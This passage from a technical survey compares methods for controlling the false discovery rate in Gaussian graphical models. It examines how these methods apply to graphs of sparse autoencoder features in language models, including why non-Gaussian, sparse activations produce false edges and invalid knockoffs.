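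Li and Maathuis ran all of these methods at q = 0.2 on the activity of 50 genes (1,225 pairs), measured in single cells. They chose the genes with the largest variance and transformed each gene's values to make their distribution closer to Gaussian.

| Method | Conditions for the guarantee | Guarantee | Edges among 50 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Yekutieli on partial correlations | Independent Gaussian observations, more observations than variables | FDR at most q in finite samples | 252 |
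| GGM knockoff filter | Independent Gaussian observations, n at least 2p | FDR at most q in finite samples | 425 |
| BH on partial correlations | As for Benjamini–Yekutieli, plus a form of positive dependence between the tests | FDR at most q in finite samples | 513 |
| Liu, two versions | Gaussian observations and regularity conditions; p may exceed n | FDR at most q in the limit of large samples | 518 and 1,225 |
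| Yu and colleagues | Gaussian observations | Claimed FDR control, with a disputed proof | 572 |

One of Liu's two versions joined every gene to every other gene. Nobody knows the true graph, so we can't tell from the counts which method had the lowest share of false edges. But the choice of method matters a lot, because six procedures with the same nominal level of 0.2 reported anything from a fifth of all possible edges to all of them. Most of the 252 Benjamini–Yekutieli edges also appeared in every other graph. The two knockoff methods reported some edges that most of the other methods didn't, and they left out some that all the others included.

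The data may also violate the conditions. Li and Maathuis checked that individual genes looked roughly Gaussian after the transformation, but they note that this doesn't show the genes are jointly Gaussian.

### How the filter performed in simulations

Simulated data have a known graph, so there the errors can be counted. Li and Maathuis used 200 variables, between 1,500 and 4,000 observations, nominal levels from 0.1 to 0.4 and 100 data sets for each setting. They tested four types of graph:

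- a band graph, in which each variable has edges to the ten before it and the ten after it;
- a block graph of ten separate groups, with edges between all 20 members of each group;
- a random graph, in which each pair has an edge with probability 0.1;
- a cluster graph of five groups of 40, in which each pair within a group has an edge with probability 0.5.

In every case, about a tenth of the 19,900 pairs had an edge, which is far denser than the sparse graphs for which the filter has no power.

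The filter and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure kept the FDR below the nominal level in every setting, usually by a wide margin. BH also kept it below that level, although no proof covers these settings. With Liu's methods, the FDR exceeded the nominal level on band graphs with weak edges.

The filter's power varied much more. On band and block graphs with positive partial correlations, it sometimes found more than three times as many true edges as Benjamini–Yekutieli, and it also did much better than the methods without a finite-sample guarantee. But with 1,500 observations, with weak edges or at q = 0.1, its power on these graphs dropped and varied widely between data sets, and for some of them it returned an empty graph. The minimum graph size explains this. At q = 0.1, the filter must report at least 1,020 edges or none, and the true graphs had about 1,900 to 2,000, so it has to find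 around half of the true edges to report any.

These results come from a version of the filter that chooses its settings from the data. The settings are the constants, the merging rule, the type of knockoff and the importance measure, and Li and Maathuis considered 880 combinations. Some combinations had good power on one band graph and none on another that differed only in the sign of its edges. Trying all 880 on the full data and keeping the largest graph would break the guarantee, so they split the observations in half and used the first half to select the combination that gave the most edges. They then ran the final analysis on all the observations, but used exact copies of the originals as the knockoffs for the first half. Because these copies provide no evidence for or against an original relative to its knockoff, the selection step does not bias the signs.

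This procedure requires n to be at least 4p, and its result depends on the random split. On the gene data, 20 splits gave broadly similar graphs with different edges. 443 edges appeared in more than half of the splits, but no theorem bounds the FDR of the graph they form. In simulations, the filter had far better power at small sample sizes when it used the best settings for each graph, but no analyst would know those settings in advance.

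### Screening neighbourhoods with dummy variables

*False Discovery Rate Control for Gaussian Graphical Models via Neighborhood Screening* (Koka, Machkour and Muma, 2024) replaces knockoffs with random noise variables, called dummies, which takes less computation. For each node, the method adds p − 1 dummies to the p − 1 candidate predictors. A forward selection then adds variables to the regression one at a time and stops as soon as it picks a dummy. The method repeats this with new dummies and keeps the candidates that enter in more than half of the runs.

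The dummies make it possible to estimate the number of mistakes. If the selection is equally likely to pick any null or dummy next, then on average fewer than one null enters before the first dummy, because there are at least as many dummies as nulls. Over p nodes, that makes at most p false entries. Dividing by the number of selected edges gives the estimated FDR,

p / (number of selected edges),

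where each direction of an edge counts separately. The analyst does not choose a nominal level but receives this estimate along with the graph. For example, if 100 nodes have 400 undirected edges, the method counts 800 directed ones and estimates an FDR of 0.125.

The estimate is less secure than the bound in the GGM knockoff filter. Koka and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most the estimated value, but they treat the number of selected edges as fixed, although it varies between data sets. Their argument supports a bound on the expected number of false entries, not the expected proportion. The theorem also covers only the directed lists. To obtain an undirected graph, the method averages the selection frequencies of the two directions, a step that Koka and colleagues support with simulations instead of a proof.

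The assumption that nulls and dummies are equally likely to enter the regression is also doubtful when predictors are correlated. Dummies, like the shuffled copies discussed earlier, are unrelated to the true neighbours. A null that correlates with a true neighbour can therefore be more likely to enter than any dummy until that neighbour has entered.

In simulations with 100 variables and 400 to 1,200 observations, the method nevertheless kept the actual FDR below its own estimate of the FDR on three types of graph. It found more true edges than both BH and the knockoffs of Yu and colleagues, especially in small samples. Another knockoff method in the comparison, based on nodewise regression, selected no edges in any experiment. Its description matches that of the GGM knockoff filter.

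That last result is weak evidence of the filter's quality, because the benchmark set every competitor's nominal level to the screening method's estimate. If screening finds R undirected edges, this level is p/(2R). At that level, the formula for the smallest graph gives a minimum of 1.02R edges, so the filter could report a graph only if it found at least 2% more edges than screening had.

### Combining nodes with e-values

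E-values are another way to handle the dependence between regressions. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the pair has no edge, so a large e-value is evidence for an edge. The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values of all m pairs from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at least m/(qk), and reports the top k pairs. E-BH controls the FDR under any dependence among the e-values (Lee and Ren, 2024, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*).

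If the procedure reports R pairs, each has an e-value e of at least m/(qR). Each reported null adds 1/R to the FDP, which is therefore at most qe/m. Summing over all nulls and taking averages proves that the expected FDP is at most q. The individual e-values do not have to satisfy the definition, as long as the nulls' expected e-values sum to at most m.

A knockoff run produces e-values of this collective kind. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (Sun, Cai and Zhong, 2025) describes the conversion, which Ren and Barber introduced. Each selected variable gets an e-value equal to the number of candidates divided by 1 + N⁻, where N⁻ is the number of W values at or below −T. Every other variable gets zero. Ren and Barber used the conversion to average many knockoff runs for a single target, which makes the result less random.

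The conversion also works for a graph. The knockoff run for each node gives null e-values whose expected sum is at most p − 1. If the analyst averages the two e-values for each pair of nodes, the expected sum over all null pairs is at most p(p − 1)/2, which is exactly the number of pairs. Applying e-BH to these averages therefore bounds the FDR of the whole graph, even though all the regressions share the same data. A non-empty graph still has a minimum size, because no e-value can exceed p − 1. It needs at least p/(2q) edges, which is 500 for 200 nodes at q = 0.2, compared with 510 for the GGM knockoff filter. A node whose own knockoff run selects nothing contributes only e-values of zero.

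Such a scheme is likely to have low power. Deng and Fu converted the results of separate groups of tests into e-values and applied e-BH at a level of 0.2. With the best of four settings, the power was 0.39 for two groups and 0.29 for ten, and with ten groups two of the settings produced no discoveries. All the selected variables in a group share the same e-value, so e-BH tends to keep or drop them together. A graph has as many groups as nodes, which could make the problem worse.

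Lee and Ren recover some of the lost power by raising each e-value as far as its distribution under the null allows. Their version never reports fewer findings than plain e-BH, but the analyst must know each e-value's null distribution conditional on a suitable summary of the data. Sun and colleagues instead average the importance scores over repeated runs and keep the top-ranked variables. Their method avoids the loss of power but controls the FDR only in the limit, and they developed it for lists of variables rather than graphs.

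Deng and Fu's own solution resembles the GGM knockoff filter in that each group has its own threshold and the denominator counts the selections in all groups. In the same simulations, it had a power of 0.57 to 0.59. For groups of equal size, its condition has the same form as the filter's with a = 1, but without the factor of 1.93. The proof without this factor requires independent groups. For dependent groups, such as regressions on shared data, Deng and Fu have to add a constant correction.

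### Bayesian and local guarantees

*A Bayesian framework with adaptive elastic nets* (2026) changes what the guarantee refers to. It computes a posterior probability for each edge of a Gaussian graphical model and uses these probabilities to control the FDR. In the usual form of this approach, the analyst adds edges in order of decreasing probability and stops when the average probability that a reported edge is false reaches q. This approach has no minimum graph size, but the probabilities, and therefore the error rate, depend on the prior as well as the data.

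*Local graph estimation with pathwise false discovery control* (Melikechi, Dunson and colleagues, 2025) estimates only the part of the graph around a few chosen variables. The paper points out that an FDR bound for the whole graph doesn't control false discoveries in any particular part of it. If 50 of 1,000 reported edges are false, the FDP is only 0.05, but all 50 could belong to the one node the analyst cares about.

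The method first finds the neighbours of the chosen variable, then the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. Each edge gets a q-value between 0 and 1, which is lower when the evidence is stronger. The sum of the q-values along a path bounds the probability that the path is not in the true graph. The search stops extending a path once this sum passes a limit. In a simulated example with 100 Gaussian variables and 200 observations, the method found 21 true edges and 3 false ones around the chosen variable. A nodewise lasso without error control found 22 true edges and 57 false ones.

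The method does not assume Gaussian data or linear relations, and Melikechi and colleagues applied it to 10,741 variables measured in only 547 breast cancer patients. Its guarantee is narrower than control of the graph-wise FDR, and it depends on valid q-values, which the method has to estimate from repeated subsamples of the data. But an analyst who wants to know what one feature connects to may find a bound on each path more useful than an average over millions of pairs.

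## What has been tried on the features of language models?

Studies of language-model features have so far used only parts of these methods. One researcher built a graph for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 27B by nodewise regression and estimated its FDR from shuffled data. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to select features that predict a label, which gives no edges between features. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a graphical model designed for on/off data but reported no error rate for its edges.

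### A nodewise lasso graph for Gemma 2 27B

The Gemma study used an SAE with about 131,000 features on layer 10 of the model, from a public collection called GemmaScope. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. On average, 134 features were active on a token, about 0.1% of the dictionary. Each run had three steps:

1. Compute the correlations between features, discard those that fail a BH test, and keep the strongest of the rest as each feature's candidate neighbours.
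2. Predict each feature from its candidates with a lasso, tuning the penalty separately for each feature.
3. Merge the results with the AND rule.

The middle step comes from *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006), which proves that, under suitable conditions, it recovers a sparse Gaussian graph as the sample grows. That result doesn't bound the share of false edges in a finite sample. The Gemma researcher acknowledges that SAE features are not Gaussian and that the graph only approximates a conditional dependence graph.

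To estimate the false discovery rate (FDR), the researcher repeated the analysis on 30 random samples of text, each with only 200 activation samples per feature. As a control, the researcher shuffled the values of each feature separately within every sample and reran the analysis. The estimated FDR is the number of edges that recur in the shuffled data divided by the number that recur in the real data.

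| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges in real data | Edges expected from shuffled data | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 95.9% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The 57,047 edges seen at least twice meet the 10% limit that the researcher had set. The researcher inspected by hand only the 302 edges seen in all 30 samples, which connect 227 features. The largest connected group has 98 features and mixed content. Several smaller groups have clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Most of the smallest groups seem to consist of near-duplicate features.

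The control does reveal one real problem, which is that chance edges evidently concentrate on certain features. The shuffled runs produced roughly 6,600 edges each. If these had fallen evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two pairs would have appeared in more than one run, but 1,981 did. Shuffling changes the order of a feature's values but not the values themselves, so any feature prone to chance correlations remains prone to them in the control.

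### What the shuffled control counts as false

Shuffling each feature separately makes all the features independent of one another, so the control estimates how many edges would appear if there were no dependence at all. But an edge in a conditional graph is also false if it joins two features that depend on each other only through other features.

In the legal example, court names (B) and section numbers (C) depend on each other only through legal text (A). Shuffling makes them unrelated, so the control has an edge between them only by chance. If the analysis of the real data finds an edge between them, the estimate counts it as genuine.

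The lasso can make this mistake however much text is used. Suppose B and C each have a correlation of 0.3 with the same four features, these four are unrelated to each other, and B and C have no other link. All variables have variance 1. When the lasso predicts C, its penalty λ shrinks the coefficient of each of the four features by λ, so the unexplained part of C still has a covariance of λ with each feature. Since B has a correlation of 0.3 with each feature, its covariance with the unexplained part is 4 × 0.3λ = 1.2λ. The lasso includes any variable whose covariance with the unexplained part would exceed λ if it were left out, so B gets a non-zero coefficient. A smaller penalty makes this coefficient smaller but never zero. The regression for B has the same form, so C gets a non-zero coefficient there too, and the AND rule keeps the edge.

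An edge of this kind would recur in real samples but hardly ever in shuffled ones. Appearing in all 30 samples is therefore evidence that an edge is not due to chance, but not that it is direct. The screening step can add more such edges, because the regression cannot adjust for A if A is not on the list of candidates for C.

If 20,000 of the 57,047 edges were indirect, at least 35% of the edges would be false, but the estimated FDR would still be 3.5%. Nobody knows how many are indirect. In Barber and Candès's simulation, shuffled copies gave an FDR of more than twice its target, which shows that the problem can occur. The 3.5% is best read as a useful estimate of the share of reported pairs that have no dependence at all.

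*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) also combines screening, nodewise lasso and a null calibration based on resampling. It applies them to GemmaScope features on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, a collection of biology text. The graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and modular, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. The two collections share only part of this structure, as one would expect if edges depend on the sampled text as well as the dictionary. Neither raw correlations nor similarity between the features' directions explains the graphs well. The regressions therefore seem to do more than copy the correlation graph, but this result doesn't show how many indirect links remain.

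### Knockoffs for a sentiment label

Knockoffs address this weakness because each knockoff keeps its original's correlations with the other variables. Enkhbayar applied them to Pythia-70M, using an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 3. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

Estimating the covariance matrix reliably requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. He made this choice without using the labels, so it doesn't favour features that match them by chance. However, it changes the question, because a selected feature carries information about the label beyond the other 511 features, but perhaps not beyond the 32,256 that were left out.

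Enkhbayar then followed the standard model-X procedure, drawing equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs using the estimated covariance matrix and fitting a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 variables. At q = 0.1, 129 features reached the knockoff+ threshold of 0.158.

In graph terms, the sentiment label is one extra node, and the 129 features are its estimated neighbours. The study does not test edges between features. At q = 0.1 and with the AND rule, the GGM knockoff filter would return either no edges among the 512 features or at least 2,612.

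According to the abstract, the guarantee holds under the usual model-X assumptions, here "via a Gaussian surrogate for the latent distribution", but according to the introduction it needs "no assumptions about feature independence or normality". The introduction is right about independence, because knockoffs allow correlated features, but wrong about normality for this construction. The formula gives valid knockoffs if the features are jointly Gaussian, but SAE features are often exactly zero, and a Gaussian copy almost never is. For example, one of the ten features with the largest W was active on only 5.2% of the inputs. The abstract's version is more reliable, but the guarantee it describes is for the surrogate, not for the features themselves.

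Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR is an average, so this list could have an FDP above 10% even with perfect knockoffs. The study also used a single random seed, and another draw of knockoffs might give a noticeably different list.

### Why the other 383 features are not noise

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about the task and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". This doesn't follow, because controlling the FDR limits false selections but not the number of real features the procedure misses. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak or because its knockoff is too similar to it. Similarity may be a serious problem here, because near-duplicate features shrink the entry in D that all equicorrelated knockoffs share.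 With Enkhbayar's settings, that entry could be as low as 0.004.

The published W values suggest that the procedure missed some features. Of the 512 values, 332 are positive, and 203 of these are below the threshold of 0.158. The other 180 values are zero or negative. The threshold rule allows at most 11 values at or below −0.158, and the paper lists five, so between 169 and 175 of the 180 are above −0.158. If all the features between −0.158 and 0.158 were null, positive and negative values should be about equally common among them. The excess of around 30 positive values suggests that some of these unselected features are real, although chance could also produce an excess this large.

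A feature that is truly null for sentiment can still be meaningful. It might respond reliably to percentages or legal terms, which seldom help to tell a good review from a bad one. Or it might respond to praise but add no information because another feature already responds to it.

The paper similarly describes the features with the most negative W values as "actively misleading" and suggests that they capture spurious relationships. But because null signs are fair coin flips, about half of the null features with a non-zero W should have a negative one, and a new draw of knockoffs would make a different set negative. If negative values marked a special class of misleading features, knockoff+ could not use their number to estimate the number of false selections.

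### Knockoffs on a network's inputs

Several other papers combine knockoffs or similar methods with neural networks, but they test a network's inputs instead of the features inside it. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diamond, which looks for pairs of inputs that jointly affect a response. For example, the effect of body mass index on diabetes may depend on the level of blood fats. Diamond trains a network on the inputs and their knockoffs, scores all pairs, and uses the pairs that contain knockoffs to estimate the FDR.

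Such an interaction is different from an edge in a dependence graph of the inputs. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips and the response is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The inputs interact as strongly as possible, but the graph has no edge between them because they are independent. Two inputs can also depend strongly on each other and still contribute additively to the response.

Two results from Diamond's tests are useful for feature graphs. First, when Chen and colleagues used standard interaction scores directly, the FDR exceeded its target. Those scores also reflect how important each input is on its own, so two important inputs with no interaction could outscore any pair that included a knockoff. Diamond had to remove the inputs' separate effects to make the comparison fair. Second, methods that used p-values from permuted data, with either BH or Benjamini–Yekutieli, also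 failed to control the FDR.

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond with shuffled copies of the inputs in place of knockoffs, but their test doesn't support shuffling correlated features. The FDR stayed below its target of 0.2, and they concluded that Diamond is robust to poor knockoffs. However, the simulation drew its 30 inputs at random from a uniform distribution, apparently independently of each other. A shuffled copy of an independent input is practically a valid knockoff, because it has no correlations to lose. Diamond also reports indirect interactions. In data on fruit-fly embryos, some of the protein pairs it reported had no direct support and appeared to be linked only through other proteins. Chen and colleagues say that the method can't distinguish these interactions from direct ones.

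*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) selects individual inputs without knockoffs. The method splits the data, trains a network on each part and measures how sensitive the network's output is to each input. For an irrelevant input, this sensitivity is approximately normal around zero, so its signs in the two parts agree only by chance, whereas they tend to agree for a relevant input. The FDR control is approximate and holds in the limit of many inputs, for a wide range of network designs.

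The main restriction is that the distribution of the inputs must stay the same under any rotation that leaves the relevant directions fixed. Sparse features don't satisfy this. If two independent features are each zero on 99% of tokens, a rotation that mixes them gives variables that are zero on only about 98%. Sawaya also notes that the FDR guarantee needs additional justification when an analyst learns or estimates the knockoff distribution from data. This also applies to Enkhbayar's Gaussian surrogate.

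### A graph of on/off patterns

Bhalla and colleagues considered the Gaussian graphical model for SAE features and rejected it. The values are sparse and never negative, and some SAEs fix the number of active features per token, so they argue that a Gaussian fit would give inconsistent estimates of conditional independence. They keep only whether each feature is active, setting sₐ = 1 if feature a is active and sₐ = −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

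p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{a<b} J_ab sₐ s_b + Σₐ hₐ sₐ ).

The field hₐ accounts for how often feature a is active, and the coupling J_ab describes its direct link to feature b. If every on/off pattern has positive probability, a coupling of zero means that the two on/off variables are conditionally independent given all the others. Couplings thus play the same role as entries of the precision matrix for Gaussian data.

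Fitting the model directly would require a sum over all possible patterns, of which there are 2⁵¹² for 512 features. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximize the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each feature's probability given all the others. In the Ising model this probability is

P(sₐ = 1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hₐ + Σ_b J_ab s_b))),

which is a logistic regression of one feature on the rest. The method is therefore a form of nodewise regression for binary data, except that it forces the two coefficients for each pair to be equal and so needs no AND or OR rule.

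A penalty sets the weak couplings to zero. The extended Bayesian information criterion chooses the penalty's strength by maximizing twice the log-likelihood minus a fixed amount for each non-zero coupling, usually log n + 2γ log(p − 1) for n observations and p features. Bhalla and colleagues use γ = 0.5. With a million observations and 512 features, this amount would be about 20, so a coupling must raise twice the log-likelihood by at least 20 to be kept. If the model were correct and the observations independent, an unnecessary coupling would pass this threshold with a probability of about 8 in a million, so about one of the 130,816 pairs would pass by chance. This calculation suggests that the criterion admits few chance edges, but it doesn't bound the FDR. A penalized logistic regression can also keep indirect links, for the same reason as the lasso.

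### What an edge means in the Ising graph

Reducing each feature to on or off changes which edges are true. Suppose that feature A measures how strongly legal a passage is, and that features B and C are more likely to be on when A is higher. B and C may be independent given the exact value of A, but they are still dependent given only that A is on, because both vary with how strongly A is on. The edge between B and C is then true in the Ising graph but false in a graph of the full activation values.

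TopK SAEs cause a further problem because they keep exactly k features active on every token. If k − 1 of the features outside a given pair are active, exactly one of the pair must be active too, so the state of one determines the state of the other. The two are therefore conditionally dependent as long as either could have been the active one. This applies to nearly every pair, so nearly every possible edge is true. Most of these dependences are probably too weak to matter, and the penalty would remove them, but a "false edge" can then no longer be defined as an edge between features that are exactly conditionally independent. The theorem about zero couplings doesn't cover this case either, because patterns with more or fewer than k active features have zero probability.

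### How well the Ising graph recovers known groups

Bhalla and colleagues focus more on groups of features that together represent one continuous concept than on single edges. For example, the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week lie roughly on a circle. They call such shapes manifolds. If a fixed group of features represents the whole shape, the features are active together and their couplings are positive. If each feature covers a different part, the features exclude one another and their couplings are negative. A grouping method should therefore use the size of the coupling and ignore its sign. Bhalla and colleagues group features this way with the Louvain algorithm, which divides a graph into densely connected communities.

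The first test of the approach used synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Each observation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds plus a little noise. TopK SAEs with 512 features were trained on two million observations, with k between 3 and 25. At k of about 8 to 16, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the manifolds. At low k, many features were shared by several manifolds and the blocks were weak. At high k, the features for a single manifold split into several blocks.

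The ground truth in this test lists the groups of features but not which features within a group should be conditionally dependent, so nobody can calculate an FDP from it. An edge between two groups looks suspicious because the manifolds were chosen at random, but it could be correct if a feature helps represent both manifolds.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues took the three features most relevant to each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of similarity on the 36 pairs. Ising couplings separated the groups well, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active when another is. Ordinary correlation and the similarity between feature directions did poorly. The comparison is small, and it doesn't show that conditioning on the other features helped, because the simpler measure did about as well.

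Bhalla and colleagues then ran the whole procedure without labels on an SAE with 32,768 features, which has about 537 million possible couplings. The procedure found separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. But they call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to several concepts, which blurs the pattern of joint activity. They give no FDR, p-value or other error rate for individual couplings or for communities.

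Another of their results suggests that groups may be easier to certify than edges. When they compared SAEs of different designs, the individual features matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations on inputs from a single known manifold corresponded closely. An edge between two features may therefore disappear with a new dictionary while their group remains in another form.

### Graphs that rely on other checks

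Other work tests feature graphs with interventions instead of controlling an error rate. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links similar features in different layers of GPT-2. Switching features off showed that the links were often, but not always, causal. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues, finds groups of features that are active together on just a handful of prompts. Removing a group for a country or for a relation such as "capital city" changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced answers that fit the amplified concept. This is good evidence that the groups affect the output, but it doesn't show how many of the links within a group are false, since a group could have its effect even if half of its internal links were wrong.

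*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) builds the graph into the SAE, which learns links between features during training. Its test uses 24 artificial features with a known graph, in which a child feature can be active only when all its parents are. The test also includes decoy features, which have no parents or children but are active 70% of the time when a particular child is active, compared with 8% overall. An edge between a decoy and that child is an error in a graph of parents and children. But unless the other features account for the correlation, the two are conditionally dependent, and a method that controls the FDR for conditional dependence would be right to report the edge.

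## What breaks when activations are not Gaussian?

Li and Maathuis assume Gaussian data so that each node is a linear function of the others plus independent Gaussian noise. Enkhbayar assumes it so that his formula produces valid knockoffs. SAE features satisfy neither condition. Some of the resulting errors are mild, but others put false edges into the graph almost every time, and more data makes these false edges even more likely.

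### The distribution of SAE features

An SAE feature is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, whereas a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. The SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) had 4,096 features and kept 32 active on each token, so the average feature was active on about 0.8% of tokens.

Some features are active far more often than others. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that a feature for a raised half of the diaphragm was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples (0.03%) and was among the easiest to interpret. Very few features in the same SAE were active on almost every sample.

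Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They took Gemma 2 2B's activations, removed the directions these features span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense features, which suggests that dense features reflect the activations and are not an accident of training. Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one covering the positive half of a line and the other the negative half.

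These shapes are far from Gaussian. A feature that is 1 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a skewness of about 4.1, compared with zero for a Gaussian. The joint distribution of the opposite pairs is not Gaussian either. If the position on the line is standard Gaussian, the two features have a correlation of −0.47. Two Gaussian variables with that correlation would both be above their averages about 17% of the time, but these two features are never both above average.

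Raw activations do not have this pile-up at zero. Each number in an activation is a sum of contributions from dozens of features, so it may look roughly bell-shaped by itself. Joint Gaussianity is a much stronger condition, because it requires the average of any variable to change linearly with any other variable. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that the activations for colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. They used template sentences that varied one concept at a time, so the result does not describe activations on ordinary text as a whole, but it suggests that a linear approximation is poor.

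### A false edge that more data confirms

Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable, and let

X₁ = ReLU(Z) + e₁ and X₂ = ReLU(Z) + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The function ReLU, which many SAEs use in their encoders, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once Z is known, only the noise is left to vary, so X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent. The true graph has edges from Z to both of them and none between them.

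Their partial correlation is nevertheless about 0.48. To see why, write ReLU(Z) as Z/2 + |Z|/2. Linear adjustment for Z removes Z/2, but it cannot touch |Z|/2, which is uncorrelated with Z. Both variables keep this remainder. Its variance is (1 − 2/π)/4, or about 0.091, so the partial correlation is

0.091 / (0.091 + 0.1) ≈ 0.48.

This value is about 5 standard errors from zero with 100 observations and about 52 with 10,000, by the usual formula for Gaussian data. FDR procedures protect against false edges that arise by chance, but this one arises because the linear relation that the test detects is real, even though the true graph has no such edge. The GGM knockoff filter has the same problem, because the best linear prediction of X₁ from Z and X₂ gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.48.

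Nonlinear relations between variables cause this error, not the zeros alone. If the graph contained ReLU(Z) as a node instead of Z, then X₁ and X₂ would each equal that node plus noise, and their partial correlation would be zero, even though the node is exactly zero half the time. In general, two variables have zero partial correlation if they are conditionally independent given the remaining variables and the conditional mean of at least one is linear in those variables. Nonlinear relations are probably common among SAE features, since each feature is itself a nonlinear function of the activation, but the SAE's formula does not determine how strong they are on real text.

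### Why reshaping each variable does not help

Li and Maathuis transformed each gene's values to look more Gaussian, and an analyst might do the same with each feature's values. This works for distributions in the Gaussian copula, or nonparanormal, family. *ARK* (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023), a paper on approximate knockoffs, defines these as distributions whose variables become jointly Gaussian after each is transformed by its own increasing function. Such functions do not change which variables are conditionally independent, so the precision matrix of the transformed variables gives the right graph.

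The ReLU example does not belong to this family. If we apply any increasing function to X₁ and X₂, their averages given Z remain flat for negative Z and rise for positive Z. Linear adjustment for Z cannot remove this bend, so both variables share what is left and their partial correlation stays positive.

Exact zeros also make it harder to transform activations to be Gaussian. Any function of a feature's value maps all the zeros to the same number, so a feature that is zero on 95% of tokens will still have 95% of its values at a single value. Breaking the ties at random can give each feature an exactly Gaussian distribution, but it does not make the features jointly Gaussian. For example, two features with opposite directions would still never both be in their active range on the same token.

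### Recognizable knockoffs

Suppose a feature is 1 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and is unrelated to the other features. If its entry in D equals its variance, the Gaussian formula draws the knockoff independently from a Gaussian with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.22. Over 1,000 tokens, the original has about 950 zeros and 50 ones, while the knockoff has no zeros, about 410 negative values and almost certainly nothing as large as 1. If the feature is correlated with others, the knockoff may instead resemble the original with noise added, but it is still almost never exactly zero.

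The swap property requires that exchanging a feature's column with its knockoff leave the joint distribution unchanged. Here the exchange is detectable because the original column has more zeros. This matters because the procedure allows any importance measure that treats originals and knockoffs alike, including the number of zeros in a column. That measure would give every feature a positive W, so the procedure would select all of them, provided there are at least 1/q features.

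No analyst would use that measure, but the lasso can also favour originals over their knockoffs. Suppose X₁ from the ReLU example is the target and Z and X₂ are the predictors. Gaussian knockoffs are linear mixtures of the originals plus noise, so they add nothing to the best linear prediction, which gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.48 and its knockoff zero. With enough data, X₂ therefore gets a positive W nearly every time, although it is null. A valid knockoff of X₂, such as ReLU(Z) plus fresh noise, would share the |Z|/2 component and predict X₁ as well as X₂ does.

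### How far the FDR can rise

Barber and colleagues bound the damage when the analyst builds knockoffs from the wrong distribution. Let Pⱼ be the true distribution of feature j given the other features, and Qⱼ the distribution that the analyst assumes. For each feature they define

Kⱼ = Σᵢ log [ Pⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Qⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) / ( Qⱼ(xᵢⱼ) Pⱼ(x̃ᵢⱼ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the observations, xᵢⱼ is the original value and x̃ᵢⱼ the knockoff value. For a null feature, this is the logarithm of how much more likely the data are as they stand than with the two columns exchanged. Its average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the assumed distribution is right, Kⱼ is always zero.

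If Kⱼ is at most ε, then the W of a null feature is at most e^ε times as likely to be positive as negative. For every ε, the knockoff+ rule therefore satisfies

FDR ≤ q·e^ε + probability that some null feature has Kⱼ > ε.

At q = 0.1, the main term rises to 0.11 when ε is 0.1 and to 0.20 when ε is 0.7. When ε is 2.3, it reaches 1, so the bound no longer limits the false discovery rate.

Kⱼ is a sum over observations, so a fixed error in the assumed distribution loosens the bound more in a larger data set. Barber and colleagues consider the case where the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds e^δ. Under their result, with a million independent tokens, 16,384 features and q = 0.1, an error of 0.01% (δ = 0.0001) raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.19.

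They also prove a lower bound. If Kⱼ is at least ε with probability c, there is a target and a selection procedure whose FDR is exactly q when the assumed distribution is right, but at least

q(1 + c(1 − e^(−ε)))

under the true one. When c is close to 1 and ε is small, both bounds are close to q(1 + ε), so the upper bound cannot be much improved for small errors. For large errors they separate, because the lower bound never exceeds 2q. The procedure in this proof is a specially constructed test and not the knockoff filter.

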